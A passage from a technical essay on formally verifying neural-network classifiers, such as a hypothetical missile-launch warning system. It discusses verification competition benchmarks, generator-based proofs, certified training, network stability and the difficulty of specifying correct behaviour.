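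The competition's benchmarks reflect this division. In the cersyve set, the properties cover the entire state space of a control system, and the networks have two to six inputs. The image sets mostly concern small changes around samples. One exception, SAT ReLU, covers the full range of up to 100 inputs, but its networks encode logical puzzles. Properties can therefore cover a large region even with many inputs, if someone can specify the right output throughout that region.

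### The size of warning data

The data formats of operational warning sensors are largely secret. Public research datasets and civilian satellites give a rough idea of the sizes involved:

- NUDT-SIRST contains infrared images for training networks to find small targets.
- CARRADA contains car radar data, including range-Doppler maps, which show how strong the echo is at each distance and speed.
- MSTAR contains images of military vehicles from synthetic-aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving antenna into a picture.
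- EuroSAT contains optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites in 13 spectral bands.
- The GOES-R weather satellites photograph a whole face of the Earth from roughly the height at which many warning satellites orbit.

The table places them beside four entries from the competition.

| Data | Format | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (competition) | five numbers | 5 |
| CIFAR photographs (competition) | 32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours | 3,072 |
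| CARRADA range-Doppler map | 256 × 64 | 16,384 |
| MSTAR radar image | 128 × 128 | 16,384 |
| EuroSAT optical image | 64 × 64, 13 bands | 53,248 |
| NUDT-SIRST infrared image | 256 × 256 | 65,536 |
| VGG16 photographs (competition) | 224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours | 150,528 |
| Ten infrared frames of the same size | 10 × 256 × 256 | 655,360 |
| Collins Aerospace (competition) | not described | 1.2 million |
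| GOES-R, one infrared band | 5,424 × 5,424 | 29.4 million |

Some radar data are more compact. A receiver can summarise each pulse by a few numbers, such as its arrival time, frequency, width, strength and direction. With five numbers per pulse, a train of 100 pulses gives a network 500 inputs. That is fewer than a CIFAR photograph has, but far too many for a grid.

Designers can also reduce the number of inputs by applying the same small network to every patch of a large image. A proof about that network then holds at every position. This could reduce the input from 29 million values for a whole frame to 4,096 for each patch. However, the network can't use anything outside the patch, such as the edge of a cloud bank that would explain a bright spot.

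Verifiers already attempt networks with as many inputs as most of these formats have. The size of warning data therefore makes local robustness harder to verify but does not rule it out. Covering all realistic scenes requires another way to describe them.

### Generating images from a few variables

Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that show a car five metres ahead. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that such images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. But engineers can define the set of all images that a particular computer model produces for a car five metres ahead. If that model has only a few inputs, a property about its images has a low effective dimension.

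Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, developed this idea for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A network reads an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The team proceeded in five steps:

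1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format the network takes.
2. They trained a generator, a network that produces an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading error. The other two are latent variables, which have no fixed meaning and account for whatever else differs between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. During training, a second network tried to tell the generated images from the simulator's, and the generator learned to fool it.
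3. They trained a smaller network with four layers of 256 ReLUs to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original design.
4. They connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network takes four numbers, and the 128 pixels are now internal values, like those of a hidden layer.
5. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angle for any values of the latent variables. From these limits they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

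For the generated images, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for some cells near the edge, where the aircraft points outwards.

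The initial results also showed that the generator often produced flawed images when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so the team narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Removing flawed images is reasonable, but narrowing the range also shrank the set of inputs that the proof covers. The limits of an ACAS Xu input set have a physical meaning, so an engineer can judge whether 12,000 feet is the right distance. Judging whether 0.8 is the right limit for a latent variable is much harder because the variable has no fixed meaning.

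Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address this by tying each latent variable to a physical quantity, such as lighting. The limits then describe conditions that an engineer can check. They tested their method on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images. Their method and the one from Cai and colleagues both divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

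| Images | Method | Proven safe | Violation found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, older generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, physical variables | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row, so the method may well settle most of them. However, the only complete result is for the older generator, whose images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out frames, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.713 for their own grey model. For the colour images, they also replaced the benchmark's network for estimating distance with one that is easier to verify. Verification is advancing rapidly, but they acknowledge that nothing formally connects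 the generated images to those of a real camera.

A generator can also start from a real image and change it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators to add fog, blur, a change of brightness or a geometric distortion to small images. For a given image x, their property covers the set

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

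where G is the generator, z is the latent code, and μ and σ are networks that compute a typical code for x and its spread. A larger δ allows stronger changes. The classifier has to give the correct label for every image in the set. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify, with 20 minutes for each.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
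| Fog, photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Shear (slanting), digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The remaining images include some on which verification timed out, as well as some on which the classifier failed. A property about fog is more relevant to a warning sensor than one about arbitrary pixel changes, because a real scene might alter an image in a similar way. But each proof still starts from one known image, so it usefully extends local robustness without covering the operating range. The taxiing study covers a range of positions and headings without needing a sample image for each proof.

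### Images the generator cannot make

A proof about generated images applies to the real sensor only if the generator can produce every image the sensor might deliver. Generators almost never strictly meet this condition. A generator with four inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of possible 128-pixel images, and even slight noise in each pixel turns a real image into one the generator can't produce.

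Sydney Katz and colleagues measured the gap by using a verifier to find the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. They also used this measure to reject a generator that had missed large parts of the centreline's dashes. But all the images came from the same stretch of runway, so the comparison can't show how the generator would perform in other weather or at another time of day.

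A safety margin can deal with small mismatches between real and generated images. If every real image lies within a distance β of a generated one, and the classifier gives the right label for all images within β of the generated ones, the proof covers every real image. Sydney Katz and colleagues suggest that future work combine generated variation with noise. The noise raises the effective dimension again, because each pixel can deviate, but a verifier can treat these small deviations as it does when checking local robustness.

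The claim that every real image lies within β remains empirical. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues cite a theorem that a well-trained generator comes close to real changes with high probability, but only under favourable conditions. Sampling gives similarly limited assurance. If 10,000 independent test images all lie within β, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of images from the same conditions lie outside it. At one scene per second, 0.03% is about 26 scenes a day.

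Clouds make it hard to keep the number of variables small. Describing the cloud over a patch by its brightness at just 8 by 8 points takes 64 variables, and halving each variable's range once gives about 2 × 10^19 parts. Fewer variables make the proof easier but cover fewer of the clouds that occur. The runway had little of this variety, which is partly why two latent variables were enough.

The usual explanation for the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is that the satellite warning system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. A generator trained on earlier images might never have produced this rare alignment of Sun, clouds and satellite. A physical model could produce it from a few angles, but only if its designers had thought to include such reflections. This favours physical models over purely learned ones for warning data, although both depend on someone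 knowing what can happen.

Individual sensor faults are simple, but they can combine in a very large number of ways. A 64 by 64 patch has about 8.4 million possible pairs of failed pixels and more than 11 billion possible groups of three. Other faults do not appear in the image. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system, and its displays showed a massive Soviet attack. An image classifier given simulated images of an attack would correctly label them "launch" even though no missile was in the air, and a proof that it does so would still be valid.

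Deception is a harder test because an adversary can look for images that the designers left out. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union illuminated American warning satellites. The Pentagon attributed it to burning gas pipelines, while others suspected lasers. Either way, a generator trained on ordinary scenes would be unlikely to produce images from a sensor flooded with light.

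A run-time check could catch some of these cases by searching for a generated image within the margin β of each new image, and marking the new image's label as outside the proven set if it finds none. The check would not have to find the closest generated image, since any within the margin shows that the proof applies. Glare, unfamiliar clouds and a flooded sensor would probably trigger the mark.

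The check would not catch a decoy that burns like a rocket engine. Its image could lie within β of a generated launch, and the proof would then guarantee that the classifier labels it "launch". If engineers add such decoys to the no-launch set, the same image may lie within β of both sets, and no classifier that uses only this image can satisfy both properties.

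## The size and design of the network

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and 13,305 parameters (weights and offsets), tiny by current standards. Its small size helped the first proofs, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' counts of the queries two leading tools settled in four sets from the 2026 competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
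|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Lattice networks (artificial test cases) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

PyRAT did worst on the smallest network. The drone queries had an average time limit of 27 seconds, compared with 116 for the ACAS Xu queries, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 drone queries. The malware classifiers have about as many inputs as an infrared patch of 64 by 64 pixels, yet SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, settled 149 of their 150 queries, possibly because the allowed changes to the inputs were small.

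The parameter count can also be a poor guide to how many ReLUs a network has. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Sixteen filters of 5 by 5 pixels have only 416 parameters, but on a 64 by 64 patch they feed 57,600 ReLUs.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A verifier has to split a ReLU into two cases only if the ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative within the set being checked. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) compares a network of 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need a split, with a network of 200 ReLUs that all need one. The larger network is probably much easier to verify, because in the worst case it has 2^100 combinations of cases, while the smaller one has 2^200.

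Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the property being verified as well as the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines stability relative to the inputs that the property covers, and notes that a ReLU can be stable on a subset of those inputs even if it is unstable on the full set. This helps explain why Reluplex was so much faster on narrow input sets.

The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs, by replacing stable ReLUs with unstable ones. A simple example shows how this is possible. If a ReLU's input b always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is active and its output is b. The same output can come from two ReLUs:

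b = ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b) + 2.

Both new ReLUs are unstable because b − 2 ranges from −1 to 1. Before the change, a verifier could use the exact formula b. Now the straight lines that bound the two ReLUs give an upper limit of b + 0.5 when the lower line has a slope of ½. A split removes the error, but a network with hundreds of such pairs may need many splits.

Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, settled 179 of the 186 ordinary ACAS Xu queries but only 82 of the 120 Relusplitter queries. The Relusplitter queries include original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones have three times the usual time limit. Some of the drop may come from the set's image networks. Rewriting also adds ReLUs, so the benchmark doesn't completely separate the effect of instability from that of size. Still, it shows that the difficulty of verification depends partly on how a network is built,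 which designers can control.

The networks built from 3-SAT formulas are an extreme case of instability. The competition's SAT ReLU set contains 100 of them, each with a single hidden layer, at most 100 inputs and at most 700 ReLUs. The number of ReLUs matches the construction described earlier, which has one for each clause and two for each variable. In that construction, every ReLU is unstable when the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. For instance, the input to a clause's ReLU, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃, ranges from −2 to 1.

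NNV proved 130 of the 139 ACAS Xu queries in which the property holds, but none of the 50 SAT ReLU queries whose formula has no solution. PyRAT proved 39 of those 50. Four tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU queries, with about 100 seconds for each. Ordinary SAT solvers can quickly solve random formulas with 100 variables, which makes the four tools' success less surprising. Verification tools are still far from being able to handle the theoretical worst case.

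### Attention, normalisation and recurrence

Splitting ReLUs is enough to make an ACAS Xu network linear, but models that read images or image sequences often contain other nonlinear operations.

An attention layer lets each part of an image, or each frame of a sequence, draw on information from the others. It multiplies values computed from two parts to get a score for how relevant one is to the other. It then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights,

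wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and uses these to form a weighted sum of further values. The layer therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the same input, which brings back the dependency problem. If x lies between −1 and 1, x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x tightens the limits, but no finite number of splits makes a curve linear.

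Normalisation layers rescale values to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation uses an average and a spread that stay fixed after training, so it is linear and adds no difficulty to verification. Layer normalisation, which is more common in transformers (networks built mainly from attention layers), divides by the spread of the values for the current input. If that spread could be close to zero anywhere in the set being checked, the limits on the result become extremely wide. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses batch normalisation to avoid this problem, and it also has a reduced number of layers and attention units.

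A recurrent network reads one frame at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Verifiers can handle it by writing out a copy of the network for each frame, but a network with 300 ReLUs then becomes one with 3,000 over ten frames. The computed limits can also get looser at each step. If each step widens them by 50%, they are 58 times wider after ten steps. Many recurrent designs also multiply the memory by values computed from the current frame, which creates the same problem as attention. Finally, a proof for ten frames doesn't cover longer sequences, and a warning sensor runs continuously.

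α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support recurrent networks, but none of the competition benchmarks whose network types Ladner and colleagues list is recurrent. One benchmark shows a simpler way to handle data over time. Its networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings in a fixed time window. They use convolution and ReLUs, take 400 to 800 inputs, and have up to 262,000 parameters. Seven tools settled all 62 queries. The robustness queries let only 2 to 16 inputs vary, which made them easier, but a warning classifier that reads a short, fixed window of frames could use the same design.

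### Image networks in the 2026 competition

Most of the competition's image benchmarks test local robustness. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. Where the limits may differ between queries, the time shown is an average.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Time limit | Proven | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
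| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, photographs in 10 classes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO, object detection | unclear | 72 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |

Several designers filtered the queries first, so these results don't measure the share of all images on which the networks are robust. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images for which basic bound propagation could prove robustness, but kept some with known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they removed images with easy proofs and used a search with 1,000 restarts to remove most images with a counterexample. The remaining queries are mostly hard ones that are likely to have a proof.

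The size of the allowed change matters just as much. For the vision transformers it is 1/255, or one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size for the other four sets. The VGG16 result is impressive because the network has 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. However, it covers 18 queries, some of which change only a single pixel. It shows that verifiers can process a network of this size, but it is weak evidence of how much protection they can prove for it.

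The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries undecided. This is partly because the filtering removed the easy cases, and attention probably explains some of the rest.

YOLO is the closest of these tasks to finding a missile plume in a larger scene. The detector takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and draws boxes around the objects it finds. The benchmark's designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. A proof guarantees that at least one box still identifies the original object after any allowed change to the image. This resembles a guarantee against missed launches, but it doesn't rule out false alarms, because the network may still draw extra boxes around things that aren't there.

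Using less memory does not necessarily make a network easier to prove robust either. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1, so they take up little memory and could suit the limited computers on a satellite. The most accurate one labelled 96% of German test images correctly. But no tool proved any of the 45 robustness queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, so most of the failures were due to the networks rather than the verifiers.

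### Certified training and its cost

Designers can make proofs much easier by preparing for them during training. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on sample images. Certified training also considers every image within a chosen radius of each sample. It computes interval bounds on the outputs for that set, then combines the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible scores for the wrong ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the basic version as minimising

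κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. A lower κ usually gives more provable robustness and lower accuracy on unmodified images. Newer methods replace the ordinary loss with the loss on the most damaging image that a quick search can find.

Interval bounds are crude, but the training methods that use them currently give the best results, probably because training changes the network until even crude bounds are fairly tight. Relusplitter changes networks in the opposite way.

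The 60,000 local robustness queries mentioned earlier tested six networks trained this way, on 10,000 images each. Standard accuracy is the share of images a network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays correct within the radius.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
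| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and ordinary classifiers have long labelled more than 95% of them correctly. At a radius of 2/255, the normal network's accuracy is at least 11 percentage points lower than that. At 8/255, its accuracy is about 38 points lower, and the network still has a proof for only about a third of the images.

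Wider networks can be harder to verify. At 2/255, the wider network is slightly more accurate than the normal one, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower and it had more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the normal one. The wider network may therefore be just as robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the 1,000 seconds allowed per image. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts took up more than 800 hours of computation without producing an answer.

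Better training may not close the gap soon. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods equally carefully and found that progress at 8/255 has stalled, with the oldest method still among the best for some combinations of accuracy and robustness. They also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, and when they chose the settings with separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. The six competition networks came from the same software library, so their figures may have the same bias.

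A loss of accuracy matters more when real attacks are very rare. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a classifier labels one scene per minute, detects every attack, and wrongly reports a launch once in a million scenes, and that there is one attack in 100 years. In that time the classifier labels about 52.6 million scenes and raises about 53 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is just under 2%.

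If ordinary training gives a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10, certified training multiplies that rate by about 3.3 for perturbations of 2/255 and by about 8.6 for perturbations of 8/255. If the false alarm rate rose by the same factors, there would be about 170 or 450 false alarms, respectively, for the one real attack, and the chance that an alarm is real would fall to about 0.6% or 0.2%. Nobody knows whether the factors for photographs would carry over to warning data. Engineers could raise the classifier's threshold to keep false alarms constant, but the classifier would then miss more launches.

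Time is a further constraint, because the system would have to run the verifier on every new scene to provide a local robustness proof with each label. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image barely changed their comparisons, and they recommend training networks that take little compute to verify. Even 100 seconds is too long for a sensor that delivers a scene every second. Plain interval bounds would be fast enough, but they prove robustness for fewer labels.

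### Keeping a warning classifier small

Published research networks for similar data are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but no larger than those in the competition. A-ConvNets, a 2016 design for the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles, has about 300,000 parameters and labels about 99% of its test images correctly. Because it is convolutional, its layers contain more than 170,000 ReLUs, over 500 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. DNANet, which finds small targets in infrared images, has nearly five million parameters and uses a form of attention.

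None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses radar, infrared or satellite images. Researchers may have verified classifiers for such images elsewhere, but the competition does not directly show how its tools would perform on them. The nearest comparison is the networks for ordinary photographs. Results for those networks suggest that local robustness to small changes in the image can feasibly be proved for a classifier the size of A-ConvNets, especially after certified training.

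How much accuracy a much smaller network would lose depends on how hard the task is. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) tested simple dense networks, in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, a network with 1,664 hidden units reached 89.1% accuracy after training for robustness. Ordinary dense networks achieve about the same, so training for robustness barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same approach reached only 57.7%, about 30 points below the most advanced networks trained for the same kind of robustness. The paper suggests that dense networks may lack the capacity for the harder task.

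A missile plume in a small infrared patch might be closer to the easy end of this range, since it is a bright spot and there are only two labels. But the classifier would also have to distinguish plumes from sunlight on clouds, fires and sensor faults, and make no more than perhaps one error in a million. Fashion MNIST has 10,000 test images, far too few to show whether a small network can reach such a rate. A loss of accuracy too small to detect on a benchmark could still multiply the number of false alarms.

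Compressing a trained network is another option. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains a network to stay provably robust after engineers remove some of its weights or store them less precisely. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, its method reached 52.2% standard and 34.7% certified accuracy, compared with 51.7% and 34.5% for an existing method. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Training took 416 minutes instead of 296 when the method removed weights. Compression can therefore preserve provable robustness, but removing individual weights may not reduce the number of unstable ReLUs.

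Designers of a new classifier have more freedom than those who must verify an existing one. *Harnessing Neuron Stability* points out that earlier methods for increasing neuron stability changed the network, so their proofs did not apply to the original. This does not matter if engineers deploy the changed network. They could also divide the task among several small networks, as in ACAS Xu, and select between them based on known conditions, such as the sensor's mode and the position of the Sun. Each network would have a narrower task, but engineers would have to verify all of them and check that switching between them causes no errors.

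A small verified network could also work alongside a larger unverified one. If the system reports a launch only when both networks detect one, a proof that the small network outputs "no launch" on a set of scenes rules out false alarms from the whole system on that set, whatever the large network outputs. But the system will also miss any launch that the small network misses. If either network can raise the alarm alone, a proof that the small network detects certain launches guarantees that the system detects them too, but any false alarm from the small network becomes a false alarm from the system. Engineers can therefore keep the verified part small and still use the larger network, but they have to choose whether the proof will cover false alarms or missed launches.

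## A specification of correct behaviour

Katz and colleagues could specify parts of the ACAS Xu networks' behaviour because every input is a physical quantity with a unit. They could write "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as a range of distances in feet and a range of angles in radians. They could also look up the table's answer for almost any encounter. A warning classifier that reads pixels or radar returns has neither advantage, so its designers need a substitute for at least part of the specification.

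### Properties as inequalities

The eighth of the ten ACAS Xu properties applies to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Its input set is:

- 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760 (any distance, in feet)
- −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π (the intruder is behind and to the right)
- −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 (the two headings differ by less than 6 degrees)
- 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 (feet per second)

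For every input in this set, either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" must have the lowest score. The aircraft is already turning gently away from an intruder behind it, and the two will not reach the same altitude for another 100 seconds, so there is no reason to turn right or turn harder.

Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, that regions with one advisory contain no stray points with another, and that strong turns do not appear when vertical separation is large. They illustrate these aims with a map, drawn from sampled inputs, of one network's advisories in head-on encounters. The map shows large areas of a single advisory, and they used Reluplex to check for exceptions between the samples. At least some of the properties therefore seem to come from how the networks already behaved rather than from an independent safety standard.

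Properties 1 and 2 cover encounters with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60. These limits are round numbers on the scale that the published networks use internally. The networks subtract 19,791.091 from the distance ρ and divide by 60,261, which turns the distance limit into exactly 0.6. Similar rescaling turns the two speed limits into 0.45 and −0.45. The team probably chose the limits on this scale, since 55,947.691 feet has no obvious meaning for a pilot.

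In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) warn that such rescaling often happens outside the network file. A verifier can then check a property other than the one the engineer intended, a problem known as the embedding gap.

A property's description in words can also cover more cases than its inequalities do. Katz and colleagues describe property 6 as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", where COC is clear of conflict. But the inequalities restrict the intruder's heading to a range of 0.005 radians, or 0.08% of all headings, and the team tested the property on only one network. Property 3 requires a heading of ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, which covers intruders heading up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly opposite. It excludes the mirror-image encounters, whose headings are near −π.

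The ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input range by volume. Property 7 covers nearly all of the range, but it applies to one network and only rules out strong turns.

### Two violations, two rulings

Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks and found inputs that violate it in 35. For these inputs, "clear of conflict" had the worst of the five scores, although the intruder was more than ten miles away and nearly stationary. A network with this ranking advises an unnecessary turn. The team accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36.

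If the previous advisory was weak left, a bias towards repeating it explains why weak left scores better than clear of conflict, but not why strong right does too.

Later results make the explanation look even weaker. In the 2026 competition, the property seems to have failed on 39 of the 45 networks. Only 36 networks have a turn as the previous advisory, so at least three failures are on networks where it was clear of conflict. On those networks, a bias towards repeating the previous advisory should improve the score for clear of conflict.

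The team treated the violation of property 8 as a defect and planned to retrain the network, because its output disagreed with the table at that input and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. They do not report comparing the networks with the table for property 2. If the table also ranks "clear of conflict" last in the encounters that violate property 2, the property was wrong, and if it doesn't, the networks are.

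A counterexample shows only that a network violates a property, and someone has to decide which of the two to change. Later verifiers found a counterexample to property 7 too, which requires another such decision. For ACAS Xu, the table can help with these decisions. It also depends on human judgement, since its designers chose the penalties for collisions and needless turns, but they chose them once and applied them everywhere. The designers of a warning classifier would have no such table and would have to judge each counterexample separately.

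### Can anyone define a launch?

Researchers largely agree that nobody can fully specify a task that mimics human perception. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it "very hard, if not impossible". *Generate and Verify* (2020) says it is impossible to specify such properties formally. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that if we could write down which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise one.

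Applied to nuclear warning, the argument has three premises:

1. To prove that a classifier labels launches correctly, engineers need a formula over its inputs that picks out exactly those that show a launch.
2. Nobody has such a formula for pixels or radar returns.
3. Anyone who had one could use it as the classifier, so there would be no reason to train a model.

If all three are true, a complete proof is impossible for now, and by the time it became possible, nobody would need the network.

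The second premise is the best supported, although missiles are easier to specify than dogs. Missiles have hot engines and move predictably, so a formula could describe many launches fairly well. Describing everything else that can appear in an image would be much harder, and no formula could exclude a decoy that produces the same pixel values as a launch.

The third premise is too strong, and ACAS Xu is a counterexample. The table already gave an answer for every grid point, but the designers still wanted a network because the table was too large. More generally, a definition can be easy to write and expensive to use. Suppose a simulator g turns a description of a scene, s, into an image. The set of launch images is then

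L = { x : x = g(s) for some scene s that contains a launch }.

To classify an image with this definition, a computer would have to search all possible scenes for one that produces it. A trained network would still be useful because it could give an answer in milliseconds.

This definition also casts doubt on the first premise, because it describes launches by the scenes that produce the images rather than by a formula over pixels. The argument therefore rules out a complete specification written directly over raw data, but leaves open how much an indirect or partial specification can achieve.

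### Robustness, invariance and monotonicity

Local robustness is the most common substitute for a specification of correct behaviour because it needs only a labelled example and a distance. Alberti and colleagues observe that the field still concentrates on it. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) attributes this preference to the difficulty of specifying properties over images, since nobody had a way to characterise sets of them.

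*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) notes that robustness over the whole input domain makes no sense for classifiers, so engineers can use it only around chosen examples. This helps against small disturbances to familiar scenes, but false alarms can come from scenes that nobody thought to include.

A more ambitious substitute is semantic invariance, which Seshia and colleagues define by dividing the inputs into classes and requiring the same output for every input in a class. In their example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer when the car moves within the image or appears larger. Similarly, a warning classifier should still report a launch if the satellite views it from a slightly different angle. Recent work on such properties includes *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). Homographies describe how the image of a flat surface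 changes when the camera moves.

Invariance covers larger and more realistic changes than local robustness, but it only compares the network's outputs with one another, so a classifier that always outputs "no launch" is invariant. Engineers also have to choose changes that don't alter the correct classification. Dimming a whole image may be harmless, but dimming one bright spot can make a missile plume look like a warm patch of ground.

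Monotonicity requires the output to move in one direction as an input increases:

if x₁ ≼ x₂, then f(x₁) ≼ f(x₂).

The symbol ≼ stands for an order the engineers choose. In Seshia and colleagues' example, a network that approves a loan for one applicant should also approve it for an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income. A similar rule for a warning classifier might be that a stronger heat signal never lowers the launch score.

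This rule would cause false alarms if it were applied to pixel brightness. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a faint plume as a launch. Sunlight on a cloud could make every pixel in the same patch at least as bright as in the plume image, and the rule would then require "launch" for the cloud too. Monotonicity works better for quantities with a clearer meaning, such as the number of independent sensors that report a launch.

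Invariance and monotonicity both compare two runs of a network. The new file format described by Ladner and colleagues can express such comparisons. Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR language can also express properties of several networks and translate them for nine existing verification tools. Engineers can now state these properties more easily, but they still have to decide which ones are true.

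### Simulators and reference networks

A simulator can supply the label that an image lacks. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, point out that ACAS Xu bypasses perception, since its inputs already give the intruder's position. To recover this advantage for images, they include the simulator in the property:

for every scene s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds.

Here g produces the image, f is the network, and Φ is the condition the network's answer must satisfy. Because the simulator places any pedestrians in the scene, Φ can require the network to detect every one without defining a pedestrian in pixels. In a proof of concept, the team trained a small network for a toy version of an autonomous car and proved that the network never missed the relevant information in its images.

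The proof covers every scene the simulator can generate, including ones nobody has sampled. But a realistic simulator may need thousands or even millions of variables, and any mistake in the simulator is also a mistake in the property. As with the generated runway images, the proof does not cover scenes the simulator cannot produce.

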